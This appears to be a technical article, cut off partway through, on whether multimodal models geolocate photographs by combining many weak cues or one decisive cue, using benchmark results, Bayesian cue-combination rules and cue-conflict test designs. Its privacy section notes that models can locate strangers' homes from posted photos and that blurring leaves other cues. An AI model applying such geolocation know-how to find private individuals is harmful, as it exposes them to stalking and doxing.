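# Do multimodal models locate photographs by combining many weak cues or by finding one decisive cue?

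## What a location cue is and what the question asks

Photo geolocation means inferring where a photograph was taken using only what it shows. It remains possible after someone has removed the GPS coordinates that many image files carry. For years, specialised computer-vision systems did this by either assigning an image to one of many cells on a world map or finding its nearest match in a large collection of photographs with known coordinates. General-purpose multimodal models (such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which accept images as well as text) can now do it without special training, and the good ones do it better than most people.

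It is less clear how multimodal models locate photographs. A street photograph may contain dozens of features that bear on its location, such as shop lettering, road markings, trees, and the pitch of the roofs. A model might combine many weak cues, or it might find one decisive cue, such as a street sign, and ignore the rest.

### The task and its scores

The input is an image and a request. The output is a pair of coordinates, a place name, or both. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, had models return a latitude and longitude, a structured address and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Researchers score coordinates by great-circle error, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location:

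d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km.

A few guesses on the wrong continent can swamp an average. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested models on 525 outdoor photographs from which they had excluded famous landmarks and direct location indicators. With web search and a two-stage prompt, Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km. So most studies also report the share of guesses that fall within fixed radii. Shi and colleagues use 1 km for the street, 25 km for the city, 200 km for the region, 750 km for the country and 2,500 km for the continent; Gemini-3-Flash got 26% of the photographs within 1 km and 58% within 25 km. Other studies check whether the model named the right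 country or city, which is a slightly different test. (A guess can be in the right country and 4,000 km off, if the country is the United States.)

Models have quickly become better at locating photographs. In early 2025, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model it tested, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 84.5% of Google Street View images and the right city for 14.2%, with a median error of 183 km. By November 2026, models were being compared with champion players. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street imagery. The models used an interactive Street View where they could turn, zoom and move. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned an average score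 equivalent to an error of 207 km, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 km. The conditions were not equal, since the players had one minute and a map while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. On a separate task, naming the street, city, state or country, the top score was 62.5%.

The models easily outperform ordinary players. In *GeoAgent*, by Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), six volunteers with beginner to intermediate experience of the game named the right country in 37% of rounds and the right city in 7%. Models exploring the same kind of scenes scored 52% to 81% on country and 14% to 50% on city.

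None of these figures transfers well from one set of photographs to another. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 places 57% of the photographs in one widely used collection within 25 km of their true location, and 35% in another. In *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models gave coordinates without first writing out any reasoning. The median error was 282 km, and only 35% of guesses fell within 25 km.

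### Weak cues and decisive cues

A cue is any feature of a photograph that makes some locations more likely than others. Its strength is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is at one location than at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steep red roofs appear in 40% of suburban street photographs from Germany and 5% of those from Canada. The likelihood ratio is 8, so seeing such a roof multiplies the odds of Germany over Canada by 8. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the cue's evidence in bits, which is 3 here. A weak cue shifts the odds only a little, while a decisive cue is strong enough to settle the location, at a stated scale, almost by itself.

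One of the photographs that Li, Yu and colleagues showed to OpenAI's o3 is of an ordinary two-lane suburban road in Hildesheim, in northern Germany.

- **The signs.** A white construction board carries an EU flag and several lines of text, and the traffic signs follow the European pattern. The flag all but excludes most of the world, and then leaves a couple of dozen countries. o3 judged the board typical of public works in Germany.
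- **The road paint.** o3 did not mention it. A white centre line would favour Europe over the United States, where centre lines are yellow, and would do little to separate one European country from the next.
- **The roofs.** Steep red clay tiles over white stucco suggested central Germany to o3. Plenty of houses in neighbouring countries look the same.
- **The plants.** o3 took the greenery only as a mark of a suburb. It rules out a desert and not much else.

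o3 answered Potsdam, with a confidence of 2 out of 5. The country was right, and the coordinates were about 213 km out.

Another photograph from the same study shows a freeway in Shoreline, Washington, where an overhead sign announces exit 176, for NE 175th Street, half a mile ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the camera about 600 m from its true position. The model also mentioned the tall evergreens, which fit the Pacific Northwest, but someone with a map could locate the photograph from the sign with little help from the trees.

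A likelihood ratio compares one location with another, so a cue's strength depends on which locations are compared. Red clay roofs distinguish Hildesheim from Bangkok very well but hardly distinguish it from Potsdam. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this in its multiple-choice country test by drawing the wrong options from neighbouring countries where possible, which removes the value of any cue that only identifies the continent. A cue's value also depends on what is already known, so a roof that suggests Germany adds little for someone who has already read a German sign. For a separate street-level task, the paper weights each human-verified clue by how much it adds to the others, averaged over every combination of the remaining clues.

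### From kilometres to bits

It helps to put errors and cues on one scale. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, derive a conversion. Suppose that at the outset every square kilometre of land is equally likely. The land area A is about 148 million km². An answer with error radius d narrows the search to a disc of area πd², so the information gained is

bits = log₂( A / πd² )

For an error of 25 km, the disc covers about 1,960 km². The Earth's land area equals about 75,000 such discs, so the answer gives log₂ of 75,000, or about 16 bits of information. For an error of 282 km, the disc covers about 250,000 km², the land area equals about 590 discs, and the answer gives about 9 bits. Halving the error always adds 2 bits. The table shows the formula's values for the five standard radii, along with the results that Shi and colleagues obtained with GPT-5-mini, a weaker model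 than Gemini-3-Flash.

| Scale | Radius | Bits needed | GPT-5-mini guesses within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 2,500 km | 2.9 | 87% |
| Country | 750 km | 6.4 | 79% |
| Region | 200 km | 10.2 | 67% |
| City | 25 km | 16.2 | 48% |
| Street | 1 km | 25.5 | 17% |

The formula treats the disc as flat, which introduces an error of only about 0.02 bits even at 2,500 km. The assumption about the starting point matters more. People take photographs where people are, so an observer who has not yet seen the picture can already discount Greenland and the Sahara, and some of the 16 bits for a city come from that knowledge rather than from any cue in the picture. A guess can also score well by landing close through luck, so the result is more meaningful as an average over many photographs than for any single one.

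Cues fit on the same scale. If a cue is eight times as probable at the true location as it is on average across the land, it raises the probability of that location eightfold, which is the same gain as cutting the search area to an eighth: 3 bits. When cues are independent, their bits add. A city-level answer therefore needs either one cue worth about 16 bits or five or six independent cues worth 3 bits each. (Real cues overlap, as the German sign and the German roof do, so in practice it would take more.)

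### The positions

The argument for many weak cues is that strong ones are scarce, since most stretches of road have no legible street name or landmark. Mao and colleagues write that precise answers usually require "combining many individually ambiguous cues", among them vegetation, soil, terrain, road markings and architecture. Some of their results fit this. They selected 80 locations themselves, leaving out any whose first view showed a famous landmark, and Claude Opus 4.8 still scored the equivalent of a 141 km error. On the coordinate tasks, the four best models averaged at most about three moves per round, so they were not moving along the road until they found a sign. They could zoom, though, and may have relied on a distant sign.

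Li, Yu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that models rely on "visual anchors, not holistic understanding". The ten models they tested generally did better on outdoor urban scenes and on images with a landmark, and worse on rural, natural and indoor ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because city streets also contain more weak cues, so a model that combined many of them would do better there too. The scene labels also came from the models' own descriptions, and on the street photographs these labels explained at most 17% of the variation in logarithmic error.

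Jiang and colleagues describe a related failure that they call a perceptual shortcut. When the evidence is partial or ambiguous, the model goes from one salient cue, such as blurred text or a building style, to a region that comes up often. A model can therefore answer from a single cue even when that cue is weak evidence and nothing in the photograph settles its location.

The mixed position is that weak cues suffice for the country and a strong cue fixes the street. Shi and colleagues hold roughly this view. They examined Gemini-3-Flash's written reasoning and found that it mentioned signage in 69% of the cases it placed within 1 km. For the photographs it placed only coarsely, it often mentioned the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). These figures count what the model mentioned, which may differ from what determined its answers. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret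 the gap between country and city accuracy similarly. They think models identify the country from vegetation, climate and the side of the road people drive on, but lack the local knowledge to identify the city. Some gap would appear under any account, though, because going from the country radius to the city radius takes about 10 more bits of information, and even an observer who used every cue perfectly would miss the city on many photographs.

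The mixed position also shows why "decisive" must be defined relative to a scale, such as country or street. Li, Liu and colleagues sort scene text, the writing visible in a photograph, into three classes. Portable text, such as a global brand name, gives almost no information about location. Cultural text, such as a local script, narrows the location to a language or cultural region. Geo-specific text, such as a street name or a postal code, identifies a place. Three quarters of their 5,111 photographs fell into the cultural class, where a sign may be close to decisive for the country but still a weak cue for the street. Even a street name may not be enough alone. "High Street" identifies a road only if the town is already known, and the town may have been inferred from another cue, such as the brickwork.

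The answer matters mainly for privacy. A photograph posted online can lead a stranger to someone's home, and Luo and colleagues found that most of the models they tested located such pictures better than non-expert humans did. If one cue is decisive, people could hide it before posting, or developers could build models without the knowledge needed to use it, such as which street names belong to which town. If many weak cues combine, hiding one leaves the others in place. To prevent the inference, developers might then have to remove much of a model's knowledge of buildings, plants, scripts and roads, which it also needs to describe pictures. When Luo and colleagues tried blurring the relevant clues, this left "alternative visual pathways" to the location. If the mixed position is right, blurring a sign could hide the street but not the country, which would be enough for most people sharing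 a holiday photograph.

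## What each way of using cues predicts

Testing whether a model combines weak cues or relies on a single strong one requires first writing each possibility as a rule that turns cues into an answer. Psychologists developed most of these rules over decades of research on a similar question, whether people who can both see and touch an object combine the two senses or rely on the better one. The rules give the same answer for most photographs, so a test needs the unusual photographs for which their answers differ.

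### Adding the evidence

Suppose a photograph comes from one of two places, A or B, and shows the cues c₁ to cₙ. An observer starts with prior odds, which are how much more probable A is than B before anyone looks at the picture. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the picture are the prior log-odds plus each cue's evidence in bits:

log₂ [ P(A | c₁…cₙ) / P(B | c₁…cₙ) ] = log₂ [ P(A) / P(B) ] + Σᵢ log₂ [ P(cᵢ | A) / P(cᵢ | B) ]

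If the total is x bits in favour of A, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + 2⁻ˣ). One bit gives 67%, 3 bits give 89% and 6 bits give 98.5%.

The sum is exact only if the cues are independent once the place is known. For example, among photographs from Germany, those with red roofs must be no more likely than the rest to show white stucco.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, derive the same sum for a model that receives a text passage and an image supporting different answers. The model's log-odds with both in view should equal the evidence from the passage, plus the evidence from the image, plus whatever preference the model has from the question alone. They then let each source carry a weight:

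log-odds = prior + β₁e₁ + β₂e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two sources' log-likelihood ratios. If both weights are 1, this is the Bayesian sum. If one is 0, the model ignores that source. A model can therefore combine cues and still be a poor Bayesian, by counting one kind of evidence too heavily. (Across the four open-weight models they tested, this sum with fitted weights predicted the answers better than a rule that followed the stronger source alone.)

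When there are more than two candidates, the observer computes the sum for each and picks the candidate with the highest. The winner can be a place that no single cue would have put first. Suppose the shop signs are in Portuguese and the cars drive on the left. Portuguese text alone points to Brazil, and left-hand traffic alone points to India or Britain. Together they leave Mozambique and a few smaller places, such as East Timor. A model that answers Mozambique from these two cues must have used both.

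### Answering from one cue

The single-cue rule takes the cue with the largest log-likelihood ratio, in either direction, and answers as if the others were absent. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied a close relative called take-the-best. Their test question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants, and a person who follows the rule goes through these steps:

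1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or you don't know whether it does, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right among pairs in which only one city has the feature. Having a football team in the top division has a validity of 87%. Being the capital has a validity of 100%, but it separates only 2% of pairs, so the search nearly always continues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Take-the-best got up to about 77% of pairs right and matched or beat every other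 method they tried, including multiple regression, which uses all the cues.

Under take-the-best, a model checks kinds of cue in a fixed order, whereas under the single-cue rule it uses whichever cue is strongest in the photograph. The two rules can give different answers when a usually strong kind of cue is weak. Suppose a photograph shows a tuk-tuk parked beneath an English "Open" sign, which favours Britain over Thailand only slightly. A model that always checked text first would choose Britain. A model following the single-cue rule would choose Thailand because the tuk-tuk is the stronger cue. Jiang and colleagues describe a perceptual shortcut from one salient feature to a familiar region, which looks more like take-the-best with a bad ordering than the single-cue rule.

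Both rules are noncompensatory, meaning no combination of other cues can outweigh the one that decides. Tallying, one of the rivals in the same competition, is at the opposite extreme. It counts the cues on each side and ignores their strength. Because tallying also combines many weak cues, evidence that a model combines them does not show that it does so well.

### The Holland example

Dutch settlers founded a city called Holland in Michigan. Suppose a photograph of a residential street shows a sign reading "Holland", and the only candidates are the Netherlands and Michigan, with equal prior odds. The sign favours the Netherlands by 6 bits. Five other cues in the scene favour Michigan by 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 bits, and for now we assume they are independent. These numbers are all invented. The table adds the scene cues one at a time.

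| Cue added | Its evidence | Running total | Bayesian probability of Michigan | Single-cue answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holland" sign | 6 bits, Netherlands | 6 bits, Netherlands | 1.5% | Netherlands |
| House with board siding | 3 bits, Michigan | 3 bits, Netherlands | 11% | Netherlands |
| Unfenced front lawn | 1.5 bits, Michigan | 1.5 bits, Netherlands | 26% | Netherlands |
| Pickup truck | 1.5 bits, Michigan | 0 | 50% | Netherlands |
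| Wide road | 1 bit, Michigan | 1 bit, Michigan | 67% | Netherlands |
| No bicycles in view | 0.5 bits, Michigan | 1.5 bits, Michigan | 74% | Netherlands |

The Bayesian observer reaches a tie at the third scene cue and switches to Michigan at the fourth. The single-cue rule gives the Netherlands throughout, with 98.5% confidence, and would still give the Netherlands if the street held a hundred more cues worth half a bit each. Tallying switches sooner than the Bayesian observer, reaching a tie at the house and picking Michigan at the lawn.

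Removing cues from the finished scene also separates the rules, though less cleanly. Without the house, the Bayesian observer goes back to the Netherlands, at 74%. If the absence of bicycles is no longer a cue, for example because a bicycle that fits either place has come into view, the observer's probability for Michigan drops from 74% to 67%. The single-cue rule predicts no change in either case. If someone covers the sign, both rules give Michigan, but with different confidence. The Bayesian observer has 7.5 bits of evidence left and is over 99% sure, while the single-cue rule uses the house alone and gives 89%.

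### Weighting numbers by their reliability

Some cues suggest a number, such as a latitude. Suppose each cue gives an estimate xᵢ with an error variance σᵢ², the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, and no value is more probable than another beforehand. The combination with the lowest variance is then a weighted average:

x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

Each cue's weight is its inverse variance divided by the sum of all the inverse variances. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²), which is always smaller than the best cue's variance.

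Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plants in a photograph suggest 50° north with a standard deviation of 4°, and the building style suggests 44° north with a standard deviation of 8°. The variances are 16 and 64, and each estimate is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 48.8° north, with a standard deviation of 3.6°. This is the same principle as adding bits, because the logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, and the sum of two such parabolas peaks at the weighted average of their peaks.

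Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the formula on people. Four observers judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it in a 3D display, felt it between finger and thumb through a force-feedback device, or did both. The researchers first measured each sense alone. By touch, observers could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the height. By sight, they could detect 4% when the display was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. With these thresholds, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clear display and 0.15 for the noisiest one. The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the observers noticed. As the display got noisier, the height they perceived moved from the seen value towards the felt one, roughly as predicted.

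Earlier psychologists had observed that vision often seems to override touch, and they called this visual capture. Ernst and Banks reproduced something very like it in people whose judgements always reflected both senses. Vision had a weight of 0.82, so touch had little effect on the result. Similarly, a model that nearly always follows street signs may be weighing every cue and giving signs a large weight because they are reliable.

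The formula also predicts that two cues that agree should give a smaller error than either one alone, while under the single-cue rule the second cue brings no improvement. Ernst and Banks found this gain in people. It is easy to miss, though, because the standard deviation falls by 29% when the two cues are equally reliable, but by only 11% when one has four times the variance of the other. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) applies the formula to models that receive the same length or distance as text and as an image, and compares it with equal weights and with fitted weights.

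### Judging whether a cue has another source

Sometimes a cue does not come from the place in the photograph. A car with foreign plates may belong to a tourist, and a restaurant in Ohio may have an Italian name. An observer who suspects this should give the cue less weight, or none.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this into a rule. The observer considers two hypotheses, that two measurements x₁ and x₂ have one source or that they have separate sources, and works out how probable the first is:

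P(one source | x₁, x₂) = pL₁ / [ pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂ ]

Here p is the prior probability that the two measurements share a source, L₁ is the probability of the measurements if they do, and L₂ is their probability if they do not. The final estimate weights the reliability-weighted average by the posterior probability of a shared source and gives the remaining weight to the estimate from the relevant cue alone.

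In the latitude example, suppose the observer starts out 80% sure that the building style is local, and an imported style could suggest any latitude in a 100-degree band. If the plants suggest 50° and the buildings 44°, causal inference raises the probability that the style is local to 93%, and the buildings shift the estimate south by 1.1°. Plain averaging would shift it by 1.2°. If the buildings suggest 20° instead, the gap between the cues is five times as large, but the probability falls to 6% and the buildings shift the estimate by only 0.4°. Plain averaging would shift it by 6°.

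Körding and colleagues found this pattern in 19 people, who saw a flash and heard a beep at the same moment and reported where each came from. The further apart the two were, the less the flash shifted the apparent position of the beep. Causal inference fitted the data better than a model that never merged the signals, and far better than one that always merged them. A later review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, describes the change from merging to separating as gradual, with partial merging at intermediate distances.

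When the choice is between named places, the likelihood ratio already includes the discount. If a tenth of the shopfronts in a town carry the town's name, and one in a thousand shopfronts elsewhere does, then a shopfront with that name gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of evidence for the town over any other place. A bigger or sharper sign would add nothing, because the remaining doubt is about why the name is there. An observer who reasons this way is still adding up bits, and the 6 bits for the "Holland" sign can already allow for the Holland in Michigan.

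Causal inference matters more when several cues share a source. Holland, Michigan, has a Dutch windmill and a tulip festival. An observer who had never heard of the city would see a sign, a windmill and a bed of tulips as three separate reasons to answer the Netherlands. Once the observer considers that Dutch heritage in Michigan could explain all three, the windmill and the tulips add much less to the evidence from the sign.

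### Why a Bayesian answer can jump

For most photographs, an observer who combines cues can still switch suddenly from one place to another, so a sudden switch does not show that a single cue determined the answer. It would show this if the observer were judging the height of a ridge, because combining cues should then produce blended answers.

The weighted average depends on each cue being a noisy measurement of one quantity, with values near the best estimate almost as plausible as the estimate itself. A "Holland" sign, however, makes the Netherlands probable and Michigan possible without making the ocean between them any more likely. Evidence from the rest of the scene then raises the probability of one place and lowers that of the other, but it does not make a location in between likely.

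The best answer then depends on the penalty for errors. Körding and colleagues assumed that people minimise the squared error, for which the best estimate is the mean of all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. This mean fitted their data better than the single most probable position did. But their five positions lay in a row only 20 degrees wide, so a compromise was a sensible answer.

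Amsterdam and Holland, Michigan, are about 6,400 km apart. The midpoint is in the Atlantic, south of Greenland, about 3,200 km from both, which is outside even the 2,500 km radius that counts as the right continent. An observer who is 74% sure of Michigan has an expected error of about 1,700 km if they answer Michigan, compared with a certain error of about 3,200 km if they answer the midpoint. A compromise is the better answer only under squared error, which researchers don't usually use to score geolocation.

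So a Bayesian observer would name one place until the evidence favored the other, and then switch. In the Holland example, adding the wide road to a tied scene raises the probability of Michigan only from 50% to 67%, but it changes the answer from the Netherlands to Michigan. To see the gradual change, a researcher has to measure the model's probabilities or estimate them by asking the same question many times.

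A smooth curve is also consistent with both ways of using cues. Suppose a researcher gradually blurs the signs in a thousand photographs and plots how often a model still follows them. Even if the model uses only one cue at a time, it will stop following the signs at a different amount of blur in each photograph, so the average will slope gently. Barua and colleagues raise the same difficulty for text and images, where the gradual shift they observed could come from a model that switches to the more confident source or from one that blends the two.

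### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

Consider a sign worth S bits that points one way while independent scene cues point the other way, with equal prior odds. If the sign is worth more than all the scene cues together, the Bayesian observer and the single-cue rule both follow it. If it is worth less than the strongest scene cue, both go with the scene. They disagree only in between:

strongest opposing cue < S < sum of the opposing cues

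In the Holland example, the two rules give different answers only if the sign provides between 3 and 7.5 bits. If it provided 12 bits, perhaps because it also gave a Dutch postcode, the Bayesian observer would give the Netherlands a probability of 96%, and the single-cue rule would give the same answer with slightly more confidence. A researcher who tests only clear, specific signs will therefore learn almost nothing about which rule a model follows.

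**Overlapping cues.** The range of disagreement shrinks further when cues overlap. For two cues, the exact sum is:

evidence(c₁ and c₂) = evidence(c₁) + evidence(c₂, given c₁)

The second term measures how much more probable the second cue is in Michigan than in the Netherlands among scenes that already show the first. Board siding, lawns, pickup trucks and wide roads all go with spacious suburbs, so someone who has seen the house already partly expects the others. Suppose that, after the 3 bits from the house, the lawn adds 0.4 bits, the truck 0.3, the road 0.2 and the missing bicycles 0.1. The scene is then worth 4 bits instead of 7.5. The sign outweighs it by 2 bits, so the Bayesian observer gives the Netherlands a probability of 80% and chooses it, as the single-cue rule does. The two rules would now disagree only if the sign were worth between 3 and 4 bits.

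An observer who wrongly treated the overlapping cues as independent would still count 7.5 bits and answer Michigan. So a model that follows the sign here might be ignoring the scene, or it might be correctly allowing for the overlap. Removing a cue can also mislead. If the lawn disappears, the Bayesian observer loses only 0.4 bits, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model never used the lawn. This redundancy doesn't affect take-the-best, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out, because the search stops before it reaches the remaining cues.

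**Noncompensatory weights.** Under some conditions, adding up all the cues and stopping at the first one that separates the options always give the same answer. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, describes one such condition from work by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage. Each cue must be either present or absent, and each weight must be larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. Later cues can then never reverse the decision made on that first cue. The Holland scene cues don't meet the condition, since the house is worth 3 bits and the other four together are worth 4.5.

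Şimşek also checked how often the two procedures agree, using 51 datasets on subjects from biology to sport. In the median dataset, the first discriminating cue and the full weighted sum chose the same option in 96% of comparisons when the cues were binary and 85% when they were numerical. One reason is that about half of the comparisons in the median binary dataset had no cues pointing in opposite directions. The condition on the weights explains less of the agreement, since on average only 17% of the fitted rules met it. None of these datasets is about photographs, but if photographs resemble the binary ones, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 in which the procedures disagree. A researcher can produce such cases on purpose with a cue conflict test, for example by editing a misleading sign into a street scene.

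**Heuristics as extreme priors.** The rules may also differ only in degree. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that both tallying and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian inference. Their priors concern how cues relate to the answer, rather than which place is likely. One such prior pulls all the weights towards zero, with the direction of each cue known in advance. As it becomes infinitely strong, the weights become equal relative to each other, which gives tallying. Another makes the observer disregard how cues vary together. At its limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity, and an observer who then goes by the largest single output is following take-the-best. (The choice of that last step matters, because counting the outputs on each side gives tallying instead.)

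A continuous range of rules lies between these limits and ordinary regression. Rules from the middle of the range predicted best on all 20 datasets that Parpart and colleagues tried. They conclude that discarding information is rarely if ever optimal, and that a heuristic may fit someone's behaviour only because it resembles the fuller strategy the person uses. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, a reply to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, similarly argues that simple rules succeed only to the extent that they approximate rational ones. A good fit to the single-cue rule is therefore weak evidence that a geolocation model relies on one cue, unless a researcher has also fitted the rules in between.

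**Unknown priors and weights.** Even in a well-designed conflict between cues, the answer depends on the model's priors and the weight it gives each cue, which can't be read from the photograph. If a model starts out favouring the Netherlands by 2 bits, because its training data contained more Dutch streets than Michigan ones, the Bayesian sum for the original example comes to half a bit for the Netherlands, or 59%. If the model has equal priors but overvalues the sign, counting it as 9 bits, the sum gives the Netherlands 74%. In both cases the model has used every cue but favours the same place as it would if it had used only the sign. Barua and colleagues address this by first measuring the model's preference with no evidence, with the text alone and with the image alone. The equivalent for a photograph is to show the model the sign without the scene and the scene without the sign.

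### The predictions side by side

Blurring a sign step by step is one of the clearer ways to tell the rules apart, because each predicts a different switching point. In the example with the 12-bit sign and five independent scene cues, the sign's evidence falls as the lettering becomes harder to read. The Bayesian observer switches to Michigan when the sign drops below 7.5 bits, and the single-cue rule switches at 3 bits. At 5 bits, the Bayesian observer gives Michigan 85%, while the single-cue rule gives the Netherlands 97%. Under take-the-best with text ranked first, the answer stays the Netherlands as long as the sign favours it at all.

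The table gives the predictions for four manipulations. The reliability-weighting row applies to numerical estimates such as latitude, and the other rows apply to a choice between places.

| Rule | Remove the strongest cue | Remove a weak cue | Add weak cues against a strong one | Blur the strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian addition | Log-odds shift by what the cue added; the answer changes only if the remaining evidence favours another place | Log-odds shift slightly, and hardly at all if other cues overlap with it; the answer changes only near a tie | Probability shifts steadily; the answer flips when their joint evidence exceeds the strong cue's | The answer flips when the cue falls below the joint evidence of the opposing cues |
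| Reliability weighting | The estimate moves to the average of the other cues, and the error grows | A small shift and a slightly larger error | The estimate slides towards the weak cues | The estimate slides towards the other cues |
| Single-cue rule | The answer becomes whatever the next-strongest cue favours | No change in answer or confidence | No change, however many there are | No change of answer until the cue falls below the next-strongest one, then a flip |
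| Take-the-best | The next kind of cue in the fixed order that separates the places decides | No change | No change | No change of answer until the cue no longer separates the places |
| Causal inference | As for Bayesian addition | As for Bayesian addition, but a conflicting strong cue may regain some influence | The strong cue loses influence as another source for it becomes more probable | As for Bayesian addition, but doubt about the source limits the cue's evidence even when it is sharp |

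## Listing the cues: what models say they used

To check these predictions on real photographs, a researcher needs a list of the cues in each one and some idea of which the model might be using. Researchers usually ask the model for its reasons and have a second language model sort them by type, which is practical even for thousands of photographs. But this only records the reasons the model wrote, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

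### Sorting explanations into kinds of cue

Jay and colleagues told models to act as competitive GeoGuessr players, describe their reasoning and the visual elements of interest, and then guess the location. An annotator model tagged each explanation with any number of 12 categories: roads and infrastructure, urban layout, signage, architecture, traffic and vehicles, vegetation, environment and climate, lighting and shadows, recognisable landmarks, language, other cultural elements, and everything else. The categories overlap. For example, a shop sign in Thai counts as both signage and language.

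Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, did much the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 300 street panoramas from the world's most populous cities. Their 16 categories included separate ones for sky, water and transit nodes (stations, bus stops and airports). For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 comparable explanations for 500 scenes, and a language model sorted their points into categories.

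| Whose explanations | Named most | Named least | Went with the best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Jay and colleagues) | Roads, urban layout, architecture, vegetation | Lighting, landmarks, other cultural elements | Signage and language |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Zhang and Cheng) | Building style, in 97% of cases | Vehicles | Transit nodes, then text |
| Expert players (Talreja and colleagues) | Infrastructure, then vegetation and architecture | Culture | Not measured |

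The cues that models name most often are not the ones that accompany their most accurate guesses. Nearly every street has buildings and few have a legible place name, so how often a model names a cue depends largely on how common it is. A cue's strength depends on how unevenly it is spread over the map. A single category can also include both weak and strong cues, as "architecture" does when it covers a white stucco house and a gable that exists only in Riga.

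The prompt affects the list too. Li, Yu and colleagues made models fill in four headings: landmarks, text and signage, cultural indicators, and spatial context. Their instructions gave street signs, business names and license plates as examples of text, and did not mention plants or climate. o3's explanations were then full of words like "sign", "road" and "lane", and the researchers concluded that it underuses vegetation, climate and terrain. GPT-4o often mentioned vegetation when Jay and colleagues gave it a more open prompt. A required field can make a large difference. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' hints about location, found that 43.6% of responses declined to name a building when the format allowed it, but only 1.6% did so when the format required an answer.

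A model could give a long list of cues whether it combined them or followed only one. In the Holland example, a model that followed only the sign could still describe other features of the street when asked for reasons. If the cues are really in the picture, a long list does show that the model could detect them and link them to places at least roughly, which it would need to do to combine them. Checking whether the list includes evidence against the answer is more revealing. A Bayesian observer who chose Michigan would still have to list the 6-bit sign as evidence for the Netherlands. If the photograph contains conflicting cues but every cue on the list supports the answer, the model may have picked the cues to fit.

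### Which cues go with correct answers

Jay and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error was close to its overall average for most categories of cue. Guesses were better when the explanation mentioned signage or language, while vegetation was a common cue but hard to use. People did well with similar categories, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.196 with GPT-4o's across photographs, so evidently two observers can cite the same kinds of cue and still find different photographs difficult.

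Zhang and Cheng call a kind of cue "decisive evidence" if the model's average error is below 100 km when it mentions that cue. A cue can meet this threshold without being decisive, because other cues in the same photographs may have revealed the location. The measure also works badly for common cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned building style in 97% of the 300 panoramas, and its average error over all 300 was 141 km. The average for building style could therefore fall below 100 km only if the other nine or so panoramas averaged an error of more than about 1,470 km. Building style would almost certainly miss the 100 km threshold even if the model relied on it every time.

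Zhang and Cheng also base an argument for decisive evidence on the spread of the models' errors. Mean errors were much larger than medians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of the panoramas within 1 km even though its mean error was 141 km. They infer that a model does very well when it finds a strong signal and otherwise guesses poorly. For example, Spanish colonial architecture might suggest Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but not a random spot 200 km from Mexico City. But a Bayesian observer would also jump between cities, as in the Holland example, and any set of photographs that mixes easy and hard ones will tend to produce a few very large errors.

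Li, Yu and colleagues used regression instead of averages. Each of their ten models labelled every photograph's environment (such as indoor or outdoor), type of scene and setting (such as urban or rural), and reported whether it recognised a landmark. The researchers then fitted two equations for each model:

P(right city) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

log(d) = w·x + b + error

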